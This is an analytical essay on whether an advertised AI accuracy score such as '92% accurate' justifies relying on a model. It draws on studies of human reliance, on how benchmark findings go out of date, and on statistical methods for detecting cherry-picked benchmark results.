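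They object that this covers only what to believe. Where a decision can seriously harm someone, deploying a model also needs a moral justification, which they argue has to come from robust human processes around it. A client who loses money over a mislabelled clause may want to know who was responsible for checking it and whether anyone could have intervened. The client can't learn either from a success rate, however accurate it is. Smart and colleagues, who all worked at Google, add that anyone who does rely on a model's track record should keep checking that it still fits the population it serves.

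Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, thinks reliability is an inadequate standard even for belief. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital trains a model to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, using positive and negative images from different collections. The model learns to base its diagnoses on the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. Even if the model is accurate in use, a doctor who believes its diagnosis may have a justified and true belief, but it is true partly by luck, like the belief of someone who reads the time from a stopped clock when it happens to be right.

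Vandenburgh argues that we should trust a model only if we are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. On this view, a belief counts as knowledge only if it is safe, meaning that it would also be true in similar situations where the person would still hold it. A belief based on a model's diagnosis isn't safe if the model would have given the same diagnosis to a healthy patient who stood a little lower in the frame.

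A general success rate can also be too unspecific to support a conclusion about an individual case. In a well-known thought experiment, one company runs 80% of a city's buses, and an unidentified bus causes a crash. Blaming that company would be right more often than not, but most people think a court would need evidence about this particular crash. The advertised 92% has a similar limitation as evidence about a particular clause, since it would be the same whatever the clause said.

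Reliabilists can reply that relying on an odd feature matters only if it makes the model less accurate in use. For the lawyer's decision, this reply is largely right. On easy clauses she makes ten errors in a hundred and the assistant makes three. If she refused to follow it until she knew each label was right, she would make more than three times as many mistakes. At 90% accuracy, her own reading hardly amounts to knowledge either. The decision rule compares her two options, so neither has to meet an absolute standard.

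A different reason to take Vandenburgh's concern seriously is that nobody can measure accuracy under conditions that haven't occurred yet. A hospital that knows its model relies on the space above the shoulders can predict, as it couldn't from the score alone, that a new way of positioning patients will make the model fail. Reliabilists can accept this and keep their theory by treating such knowledge as evidence about how reliable the model will be. The bus case is harder for them because a court has to justify its verdict to the particular company it blames, and a low overall error rate may not be enough for that.

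### A score belongs to one version

Even a well-chosen reference class goes out of date when the developer changes the model. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and counted a finding as expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by September 2026:

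| Result | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

Most of the expired findings were failures that newer models no longer show, such as miscounting letters or overlooking facts in the middle of a long document. A user who still believes them will rely on current models too little. The three findings that strengthened, including the tendency of models acting as judges to favour their own answers, carry the opposite risk of relying on models too much. The 50 findings were famous, so 44% isn't an estimate for research on language models in general. A finding that expired on the overall trend could also still be true of some models.

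In one 2023 experiment, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited didn't exist. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models and found that they rarely invent references, though some still do. Even a low rate may be too high for a lawyer. If checking a citation costs \$5 and filing a fake one costs \$5,000, she should skip the check only if more than 99.9% of the model's citations are real.

Published evaluations tend to describe old models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications of comparative studies of language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the study appeared online. In 2026, 68.7% of the publications covered models at least a year old. Posting results before peer review shortens this lag; in 2024, the median was 226 days for preprints and 504 for journal articles. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about Queen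 and Zou's work, Turner (2026) describes an April 2026 paper that reported students outperforming "generative AI" on some types of exam question. The paper had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and acknowledged this limitation.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) uses "claim currency" to mean the extent to which a conclusion still holds after such changes. A result for one system becomes misleading when someone rewrites it in the present tense, as in "large language models achieve 68%". A single new release can overturn a ranking, while a finding about how far students trust AI may stay informative for years. The paper recommends that researchers identify the system they tested, date the claim, and publish updates alongside the original.

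An update can change what a user should do even if the overall score stays the same. Suppose the next version of the contract assistant gets 99% of easy clauses right and 64% of hard ones. On the developer's test, that is 396 plus 64, or 460 out of 500, so the company can still advertise 92%. But following the assistant on a hard clause now costs \$72 on average, up from \$56, while doing the work herself costs the lawyer \$60. She should stop following it on hard clauses, but she can't learn that from the advertised score.

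## How do people's decisions respond to reported accuracy?

A lawyer who sees an AI assistant advertised as "92% accurate" may follow its advice too often, too rarely, or as often as she would have without the number. Many experiments have measured how people use an AI's advice, but only some tell participants how accurate the AI is.

### Measuring reliance

In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and may then switch to it. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. The informative cases are the disagreements, since somebody who already agrees with the AI has nothing to switch. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, define three measures on them:

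$$\text{switch rate}=\frac{\text{switches to the AI's answer}}{\text{all disagreements}}$$

$$\text{over-reliance}=\frac{\text{switches to a wrong AI answer}}{\text{disagreements where the AI is wrong}}$$

$$\text{under-reliance}=\frac{\text{refusals of a right AI answer}}{\text{disagreements where the AI is right}}$$

If the lawyer who is right on 90% of easy clauses and 80% of hard ones makes errors independently of the assistant, they disagree on about 86 of the developer's 500 clauses. The assistant is right on 53 of those and she is right on 33. If she switches to the assistant's answer on 40 of the 53 and 15 of the 33, her switch rate is 64%, her under-reliance is 25% and her over-reliance is 45%. Her accuracy rises from 88% to 93%.

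The assistant is 92% accurate overall but right in only 62% of the disagreements, because she also gets most of the easy clauses right. When they disagree on hard clauses, it is right 39% of the time. So even an honestly reported accuracy score doesn't tell her how often to switch to the assistant's answer. These measures also leave out the roughly seven clauses that both get wrong, where the assistant's agreement may make her more confident in a mistake.

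Srinivasan and Thomason had medical doctors make 30 diagnoses each with a simulated AI. After each case, the doctors saw the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Trust was self-reported rather than assigned, so other factors could explain part of these differences. But if a high advertised score simply raises trust, we should expect people to reject fewer correct answers and accept more wrong ones.

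### Telling people the accuracy

Several experiments have found that people rely more on a system described as more accurate, according to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). These include an early experiment by Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach, published in 2019.

The effect of reported accuracy isn't always large. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to spot deceptive writing with a model's help. They trusted the model about as much when told it was about 87% accurate as when shown a heatmap of its reasons without any accuracy figure. Even a random heatmap raised trust. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), also on deceptive writing, found that guidelines and an accuracy statement didn't significantly increase trust.

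People can also rely far too little on an AI when they are told its true accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual reasoning puzzles (Raven matrices) and told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. People solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers, which is far below what they would probably have scored by copying every answer. Explanations of the answers then made them more confident but no more accurate. Because everyone was told the same figure, the experiment can't show how it affected their reliance, only that being told it wasn't enough to make them follow the AI most of the time.

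None of these experiments compares an honest score with one that a developer selected, and none varies a benchmark result or a leaderboard rank. They offer only indirect evidence about selected scores. If a higher number makes people rely on a system more, an inflated number should too. There is even less evidence on how people respond when they learn about the selection. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), on how computer scientists use language model leaderboards, cites research on social media, where most users in one study hadn't known that an algorithm curated their feed. When they found out, they reconsidered how far they trusted it. Leaderboard readers might do the same if they learned that a company had tested fifty variants, but nobody seems to have run that experiment.

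### Following right answers and catching wrong ones

In their second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 people ten hard puzzles each. One group worked alone, and four groups had an AI that was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. The group working alone got 24.6% of its answers right, and the groups with the AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Copying the AI every time would have scored 60%, so people gained almost nothing by judging its answers themselves.

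Participants agreed with the AI's right answers far more often than they recovered from its wrong ones, where recovering means rejecting the wrong answer and finding the right one. Those who saw a language model's explanation agreed with 84.2% of the right answers and recovered from 16.2% of the wrong ones. Those who saw the AI's probability for each option agreed with 75.8% and recovered from 37.5%. The differences between the groups weren't statistically significant.

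Low recovery doesn't necessarily mean that people relied too much on the AI. People working alone solved only a quarter of the puzzles, so most would have missed the answer even if they had ignored the AI. Recovery depends on how well a person can do the task unaided, and a lawyer with the contract in front of her is in a much better position to recover than someone stuck on a Raven puzzle.

The results were different on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, where the AI was again 60% accurate. People scored 48.5% when they saw only its answers and 72.5% when they also saw its explanations. With the explanations, they corrected 47.5% of its errors. The explanations may have helped because a reader can check the steps of a written argument about a logic question. No group in the LSAT experiment worked without the AI, so we don't know how well people would have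 scored alone.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates two ways that an interface can change reliance. Its AI was right 75% of the time. If people follow a share $x$ of its right answers and override a share $y$ of its wrong ones, they act appropriately in

$$0.75\,x+0.25\,y$$

of all cases. Always following the AI gives 75%. Participants managed 61.8% with the plainest interface and 66.9% with the richest. The richer interfaces made people follow the AI more often, but they didn't help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Overriding the AI was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

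### Can an inflated score improve decisions?

If people often follow a good AI too little, a score that exaggerates its accuracy might push them closer to the right amount. The evidence for under-trust is fairly strong. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analysed data on 643 workers who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. In a simple version of their model, the worker adds up the evidence for an answer, measured in log-odds:

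$$\hat\ell=\ell_H+\hat\beta\,\ell_A$$

Here $\ell_H$ is the worker's own evidence, $\ell_A$ is the AI's, and $\hat\beta$ is the weight she gives the AI's evidence. If she and the AI draw on separate evidence, the best weight is 1. Kong and colleagues estimated 0.285. At that weight, AI evidence that should make an undecided worker 92% sure of an answer makes her only 67% sure. If there were two possible answers and she started out 70% sure of the other one, she would keep it when she should switch.

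AI help still raised the workers' accuracy by 21 points, but GPT-4o would have done better alone than the workers did with it. In a simulation, correcting the workers' trust added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama, so under-trust reduced accuracy more with the stronger AI. Both models date from 2024. If trust has since grown more slowly than AI's abilities, under-trust could now reduce accuracy even more, though the study can't show that.

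More trust isn't always better in this model. If a worker and an AI both rely on the same textbook argument, they have only one piece of evidence between them. A worker who counts it twice can end up less accurate than she was alone, so some under-trust protects her in this case.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made more accurate final decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been.

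For the lawyer, the effect depends on the clauses. Suppose an inflated score makes her switch in an extra 10% of disagreements, whoever is right. If the assistant is right in a share $q$ of $D$ disagreements, the number of clauses she gets right changes by

$$0.1\,D\,(2q-1).$$

On the developer's mix, $D$ is 86 and $q$ is 62%, so she gains two clauses in 500. At the firm where half the clauses are hard, the gain on easy clauses and the loss on hard ones cancel out. On hard clauses alone, she does worse. An inflated score can therefore help a user who relies too little on a system that is usually right when the two disagree. It helps by raising her reliance on all clauses, including those where she already relies on the assistant too much.

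### The confidence gap

An AI's confidence in each answer could help people decide when to rely on it, if they received that information and acted on it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people receive it. They recorded each model's internal probability that its answer was right, then showed people only the answer and a written explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

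People were generally overconfident about the multiple-choice answers. They were also much worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. The measure is again AUC, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | People reading its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

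Longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at spotting errors.

The overconfidence partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions. They picked questions across levels of model confidence, so the set had a larger share of doubtful cases than the full benchmark, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% right. Someone who expected the model to perform as it usually does would have looked overconfident on this set. The gap in AUC is better evidence because it compares people and models on the same questions and doesn't depend on their average confidence.

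Explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" changed people's estimates considerably. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers selected only responses whose wording matched the model's real confidence. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. They had learned when to doubt the model, but mostly didn't know enough to correct it. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on those questions. A lawyer who doubts a label can read the clause or ask a colleague, so she could gain more from such wording.

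Nizri and colleagues tested whether calibrated probabilities change what people do. Participants saw a rain forecast and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, or saw a forecast of loan repayment and rated how likely they were to approve the loan. Calibrating the rain model cut its average calibration error from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8, but that alone didn't bring decisions closer to the predictions.

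A further correction did. It comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, in which people treat a stated probability $p$ as if it were

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

With the researchers' value of $\gamma$, 0.71, a stated 92% feels like about 81%. They reversed the formula so that the displayed numbers would feel like the true ones. A true 92% would be displayed as about 98%. People's decisions then followed the predictions more closely than under any of the other methods, but their ratings of trust in the model didn't differ.

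Closer agreement between decisions and predictions doesn't prove that the decisions were better. Adjusting a published score this way would also be risky. A buyer who took the 98% literally would expect 10 errors in 500 clauses and get 40, and she couldn't tell this well-meant adjustment from cherry-picking.

### From seen successes to unseen tasks

People rarely have a score for the exact task they need done, so they generalise from what they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this pattern of inference the human generalisation function. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them how it had answered another, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks.

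For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, they often relied on how similar or difficult the questions seemed, which is a weaker guide to a language model's performance than to a person's. One model solved an economics problem but failed at basic arithmetic. Given two nearly identical questions about keeping track of football players as they swapped positions, the model got one right and the other wrong.

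This can make a better model worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem will probably give it all her calculus, including the single-variable problems it always gets wrong. Demonstrations chosen to impress carry the same risk, even if they are all genuine.

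To compare models, the researchers scored people's expectations with

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b)=y\,b+\alpha\,(1-y)(1-b),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model is right, $b$ is the person's belief that it will be right, and $\alpha$ sets how much errors matter. A user with a given $\alpha$ relies on the model when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, 0.569. At 99%, it had the worst, 0.379.

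The second result is weaker than it sounds. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at that threshold, and the beliefs came from a program trained to predict people's answers. The score is also scaled so that at high thresholds it mostly measures how much people doubt a model's wrong answers, however few there are. GPT-4 could therefore cause less total harm by making fewer errors, even if people doubted each one slightly less. The result does suggest that people's doubts didn't match the errors any better as the models improved.

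People's beliefs about an AI's accuracy also carry over between tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. It was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. People whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about 3 to 4 points higher. The researchers count this as a failure to reset, but some carry-over is reasonable, because a model that is good at one thing is often good at others. However, a company can exploit it by advertising an excellent score on software licences, which may raise a shipping lawyer's expectations even if the advertisement never mentions shipping.

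### Does experience correct a misleading score?

An obvious objection is that if the assistant is worse than advertised, the lawyer will notice its mistakes and rely on it less. There is good evidence that observed accuracy matters. Nizri and colleagues summarise a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected their trust, while the confidence attached to each prediction had little effect.

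But people learn slowly, even in good conditions. Biswas and colleagues' participants saw the right answer after every trial, but changed their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose the lawyer gives the advertised 92% as much weight as ten cases of her own, then sees the assistant label ten hard clauses with its true accuracy of 72%. She should expect 82% accuracy. If she changed her estimate by only half as much as she should, she would still expect 87%.

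Some people make the opposite mistake and give up on a good system after one bad answer. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), researchers truthfully told participants that an AI was 85% accurate, but also warned them that it could miss images that look easy to people, so that a single error wouldn't destroy their trust.

Using an AI system may also make its inflated accuracy score seem right. According to Nizri and colleagues, a 2019 study by Yu and colleagues found that trust tended to grow with use if a system was at least 70% accurate. An assistant advertised as 92% accurate but right only 84.5% of the time would be well above that threshold.

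The strongest evidence on feedback comes from Jones and colleagues. In one of their experiments, students discussed four questions with an AI that argued for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. Half of them learned the correct answer after each conversation. For the fifth question, the researchers chose one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, 95% on average, and had the AI argue for the wrong answer. These are the shares of students who gave in:

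| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Told the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Not told | 38% | 48% |

When students got feedback, the AI's record made a large difference to how willing they were to follow its advice. Without feedback, they were about as willing to follow an adviser that had misled them four times as one that never had, and the difference wasn't significant. Across the experiments, trust usually started high and fell only when feedback exposed errors.

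The top left figure comes from the closest thing to a direct test of a cherry-picked record in these experiments. The researchers arranged for these students to see the AI succeed four times and then fail, and two-thirds gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. However, the students saw individual cases rather than a score. The AI had also been instructed to persuade them, so an ordinary assistant might mislead fewer people.

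Professionals have more at stake than students, which should make them more careful, and higher stakes do seem to help somewhat. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to advice that was usually wrong almost stopped admitting ignorance and became more confident. Rewarding accuracy made them seek the advice less and answer more accurately, but only partly restored their willingness to say they didn't know.

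Experience is most likely to correct people's trust in a reported score when feedback is quick and clear and covers the answers they accepted as well as those they questioned. A programmer who runs the code often gets that kind of feedback within minutes. Jones and colleagues point out that in other fields feedback may arrive late, depend on many other causes, or never come. For legal work, Williams distinguishes errors that appear in an AI's output, such as an invented citation, from omissions, such as a controlling case it failed to mention. Nothing in the output points to an omission, so finding one means doing the work again.

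The number of cases matters too. An assistant with 84.5% accuracy will get four clauses in a row right about half the time. The lawyer would need the true labels of a little over 100 randomly chosen clauses to have an 80% chance of detecting, with a test at the usual 5% significance level, that its accuracy is below 92%. If she checks one label in twenty, she would have to work through more than 2,000 clauses, and the developer may have replaced the model before she finishes.

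## How can outsiders tell whether reported scores were selected?

Outsiders usually can't tell from a score alone, because they need to know what the developer left out, such as lower-scoring variants and skipped benchmarks. They can still find out how much is missing, and whether a published lead would hold up if the developer had picked the best of several variants.

### Gaps in the public record

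Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, merged about 102,000 published results into one database covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was no second figure to compare it with.

Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Most of the rest came from leaderboards and other outside testers, who have less reason to make a particular model look good.

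When several organisations reported the same metric for the same model, their scores often disagreed. The gap exceeded the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 such groups (51.9%). Across all of the roughly 900 pairings with more than one reporting party, the figure was only 7.2%, so 51.9% is not the failure rate of repeated tests in general.

The threshold is also a poor way to detect selection. It doesn't account for sampling error, so two extra right answers on a 30-question test are enough to exceed it. But the best of ten equally good contract assistants would score only about 1.9 points too high on a test of 500 clauses, which isn't enough to exceed the threshold.

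Different settings can also explain a disagreement, but readers can seldom check them. In 96.5% of cases, the database lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. In 180 pairings that both the developer and an outsider had reported, Reuel and colleagues found that the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers' entries included none.

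Some of these gaps may come from the database rather than the original reports. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in, but the project had matched only 211 of the 635 benchmarks to a documentation record. An import program can also miss a setting that the original report mentions.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) read the benchmark papers for *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*. They had found two scores on SWE-bench Verified, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. After an afternoon of reading, they knew that the two reports had used different scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and controls when it stops), but they still didn't know which score to cite.

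They then gave twelve well-known benchmark papers a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully they described each of five things: the exact benchmark, the scaffold, the model's settings, the cost of running it, and the kinds of failure. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer or coding tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a score came from one attempt per task or from the best of a thousand.

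One person did all the marking in a single pass, and some of the marks are hard to reconcile. For example, AgentBench got full marks for its settings and SWE-bench got half, although the papers introducing them both name the sampling method, indicate one attempt per task, and leave out the software that ran the open models.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a second auditor could reasonably change two or three marks. Three half-point changes would move the agent average by less than 0.04, so the gap between the two groups would remain. The scaffold category, which doesn't apply to the older tests, raises the agent average slightly. They suggest it pulls the average down, but the average without it is lower, at 0.36.

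Twelve hand-picked papers can't represent the whole field, and because they introduce benchmarks, they are weak evidence of what companies disclose when they launch a model. Every zero was for an omission, and the auditor found no false statements. A careful experiment can get a low mark because its paper leaves out details.

### How many hidden variants could a lead survive?

Outsiders don't know how many variants a developer tried, so Yang and Chen ask how many it could have tried before its published lead over a rival stopped being convincing.

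Suppose the contract assistant labels 460 of 500 clauses correctly and a rival labels 440. The assistant alone is right on 40 clauses, and the rival alone is right on 20. The calculation goes like this:

1. Divide the lead by its standard error. Here the lead is 4 points and the standard error about 1.5, so $z$ is 2.6.
2. Assume that none of the developer's $k$ variants is truly better than the rival. A misleading lead is most likely if all of them are exactly as good as the rival, so use that case.
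3. Calculate the probability $p_k(z)$ that the best of the $k$ variants would lead by at least this much through luck.
4. Find the largest $k$ for which that probability is no more than 5%.
5. Repeat for different correlations between the variants' scores, and plot the results as a curve.

The probability in the third step is

$$p_k(z)=1-\mathbb{E}_G\!\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{z-\sqrt{r}\,G}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)^{k}\right],\qquad r=\frac{1+\rho_w-2\rho_b}{2-2\rho_b}.$$

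Here $\rho_w$ is the correlation between two variants' scores, $\rho_b$ is the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's, and $G$ is a standard normal variable representing the luck that all the leads share. Two variants' leads have correlation $r$, partly because each lead is a variant's score minus the same rival's score.

If only one variant was tested, luck alone would produce the assistant's lead about once in 200 tries. The lead would still be statistically significant at the 5% level with up to ten hidden variants, however correlated they were, or with any number of identical ones.

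A real lead of almost the same strength, with $z = 2.61$, put one model first on the original Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The lead would survive 13 hidden variants at a correlation of 0.42 and 17 at 0.56. To survive 27, the number of private variants reported for Meta on Arena, it would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 if the calculation also allows for selection in the estimates of $\rho_b$ and the standard error. The highest correlation in the model families that Yang and Chen measured on comparable scores was 0.79.

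The curve shows only what a reader must assume to accept the lead. Only the model's developer knows whether that assumption is true, and none of this is evidence that the developer tested hidden variants.

The correlation on the curve has to be the lowest between any two variants. If a developer has nine near-copies and one variant that behaves quite differently, the average correlation could be high, but the different variant still gives the developer an extra chance at a lucky score.

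### Why 391 of 394 leads failed before any correction

Yang and Chen checked 394 leads on the same leaderboard, each between neighbouring models from different providers. Of these, 391 were too small to be statistically significant even if the developer had tested only one variant. The median $z$ was 0.17, while significance required about 1.64.

That number is less striking than it looks, because neighbours in a list of 395 models are bound to have similar scores. A comparison between the first model and the hundredth could still be clear. The result is a good reason to ignore differences of one place on a crowded leaderboard. Chance alone is enough to explain such a lead, so hidden variants hardly matter there.

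Of the three leads that passed, two failed when Yang and Chen assumed 27 variants with a correlation of at least 0.56. The method didn't apply to the third because the two models were too similar, but a cruder correction that doesn't use a correlation still supported that lead. On the leaderboard's second version, the fourth-place model's lead held up under every adjustment in their main analysis.

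The verdicts depend on the correlation, which is easy to measure wrongly. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on 14,042 MMLU questions and 1,319 GSM8K mathematics problems. The typical correlation between two versions was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but only 0.46 for the score that determines the ranking.

The ranked score gives each benchmark equal weight, however many questions it has. The chance error that benchmark $b$ contributes to the average of $B$ benchmarks is

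$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_b}{B^2\,n_b},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_b$ is the variance of a single question's result and $n_b$ is the number of questions. A short benchmark therefore adds much more noise. GSM8K supplied under 9% of the questions but 91% of the variance in the ranked score. The versions' results had a correlation of 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU, and weighting those by their shares of the variance gives about 0.45. Pooling the questions lets MMLU dominate instead.

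Luck inflates the best score 2.3 times as much at a correlation of 0.46 as at 0.90, so an auditor who used the pooled figure would be far too lenient.

The 0.46 correlation treats the questions as a random draw but MMLU's 57 subjects as fixed. When Yang and Chen treated the subjects as a random draw too, MMLU contributed much more of the noise and the correlation rose to 0.92. An auditor has to decide what other test the developer might have faced before judging how much luck could have affected the scores.

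The method also assumes that the developer chose all its variants before seeing any scores, so it doesn't cover adaptive reuse of a test.

### Do models do better on the benchmarks that developers publicise?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for selection in benchmark choice. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that

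$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The scale makes it possible to compare models that took different tests.

A benchmark counted as "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had ever published its own model's score on it. If developers train for these benchmarks, or choose the ones on which their models do well, models should look more capable on them than on other benchmarks.

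Unpublicised benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so the team kept only benchmarks created since 2024. That left nine publicised benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unpublicised ones that had results for the most models. They estimated each model's capability from each set, using one benchmark shared by both sets to put the estimates on the same scale, and repeated this with different shared benchmarks.

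Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the publicised set, which is two to three months of progress at the best models' rate of about 0.55 units a year. The team then split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each shared benchmark to see how large a gap chance would produce. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, so the gap wasn't statistically significant.

This is mild evidence against large and widespread inflation. With so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. It also treats a benchmark as "optimized-for" for every model after a single company announcement, so it can't distinguish a company that reported only its best five of the nine benchmarks from one that reported them all.

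Even a clear gap would have been hard to interpret, because developers may work harder on skills that customers pay for. The publicised benchmarks are mostly about coding, mathematics and using a computer, while the unpublicised ones on the team's list include computer games and computer-aided design. Where a model had several scores under different settings, the team kept the highest, so the data already contained some selection. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the work and employs two of the five authors.

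### Preregistration and publishing every score

Better evidence would have to come from rules that developers follow before and during testing. In preregistration, before seeing any results, a developer writes down what it will test and how, and has someone else date the document. For the contract assistant, the plan might name the March version, a fresh set of 500 clauses, one run per clause and separate rates for easy and hard clauses. If the advertisement then reported the best of five runs, anyone could see that this differed from the plan.

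Preregistration works well when nobody could have seen the results beforehand, for example because an outside tester holds the test items. It is weak on a benchmark that anyone can download, because the developer can test ten variants in private and then register a plan to test the best one.

Preregistration also seems to be rare. Reuel and colleagues cite PREP-Eval, a protocol for preregistering AI evaluations, but none of the benchmarks in their database had a link to a preregistered plan. Some plans may exist without a link.

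Publishing every score would remove this kind of selection bias. A leaderboard operator that runs the tests itself, such as Arena, has a log of the scores and could publish it. When developers download a benchmark and run it themselves, only they have that log. Developers would also need a rule for what counts as a variant, because training a single model can produce hundreds of saved versions.

Yang and Chen suggest that operators ask for the number of candidates and a record showing that the developer fixed those candidates in advance, then publish the sensitivity curve next to the score. They point out that a declared number doesn't prove the developer followed the rules. But if the developer released every candidate's results, a statistician could measure the correlations instead of guessing them.

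### Independent testing

An outside tester can give the buyer an unselected score by testing the assistant on new clauses, but usually can't prove that the old score was selected. Picking the best of ten equally good variants raises the score by 1.9 points on average, but a developer that tested one variant once would get an increase at least that large by chance about 6% of the time. Even a retest on a million clauses, which would measure the assistant's true accuracy almost exactly, couldn't show whether the old score came from selection or from luck on a single test.

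A pattern across many products is easier to detect. Suppose 25 companies each advertised an assistant's score on its own set of 500 clauses, and an independent tester then retested each assistant on 500 new ones. If all 25 companies had picked the best of ten, the scores would fall by 1.9 points on average, with a standard error of only about 0.3. The tester would also have to show that the new clauses were no harder than the old ones, and the copy of ImageNet shows how difficult that is.

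The fresh score is more useful to a buyer, such as a law firm, because the buyer can use it without knowing whether the developer got lucky or chose which scores to report.

Outside assessments are often missing from developers' reports. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate project from Evaluation Cards, proposes a short standard summary of a model's evaluations and includes example cards filled in from the available reports. In the cards for two open models, OLMo 2 7B Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, the section on third-party risk assessment contained only "N.A.". The Qwen card also had no metric for six of its eleven capability scores.

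They also want developers to publish a way to challenge a reported result, with deadlines for replying. That would help an outside tester whose score is well below the advertised one.

### Reporting and appraisal guidelines in medicine

Medical researchers have two standard tools for studies of models that predict a patient's condition or future health. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist of what these studies should report, including where the patients came from and how the researchers defined the outcome. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers judge whether a study is likely to be biased and whether it applies to their own patients. It covers the participants and data, predictors, outcome and analysis.

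The first Epic sepsis model shows why TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI are both useful. The model could use a doctor's antibiotic order to predict sepsis, even though the order may mean that the doctor already suspects it. A report that followed TRIPOD+AI would let readers see how the developer had defined the inputs and the outcome. A reader using PROBAST+AI should then notice that the inputs overlap with the outcome, and distrust the score.

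A study can therefore meet every item of TRIPOD+AI and still have a high risk of bias. Neither tool can reveal a variant omitted from the paper or make a company publish a study. AI developers outside medicine could still adopt the separation between describing a test and judging it, since much of the work on AI reporting covers only the description.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Developers must declare the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

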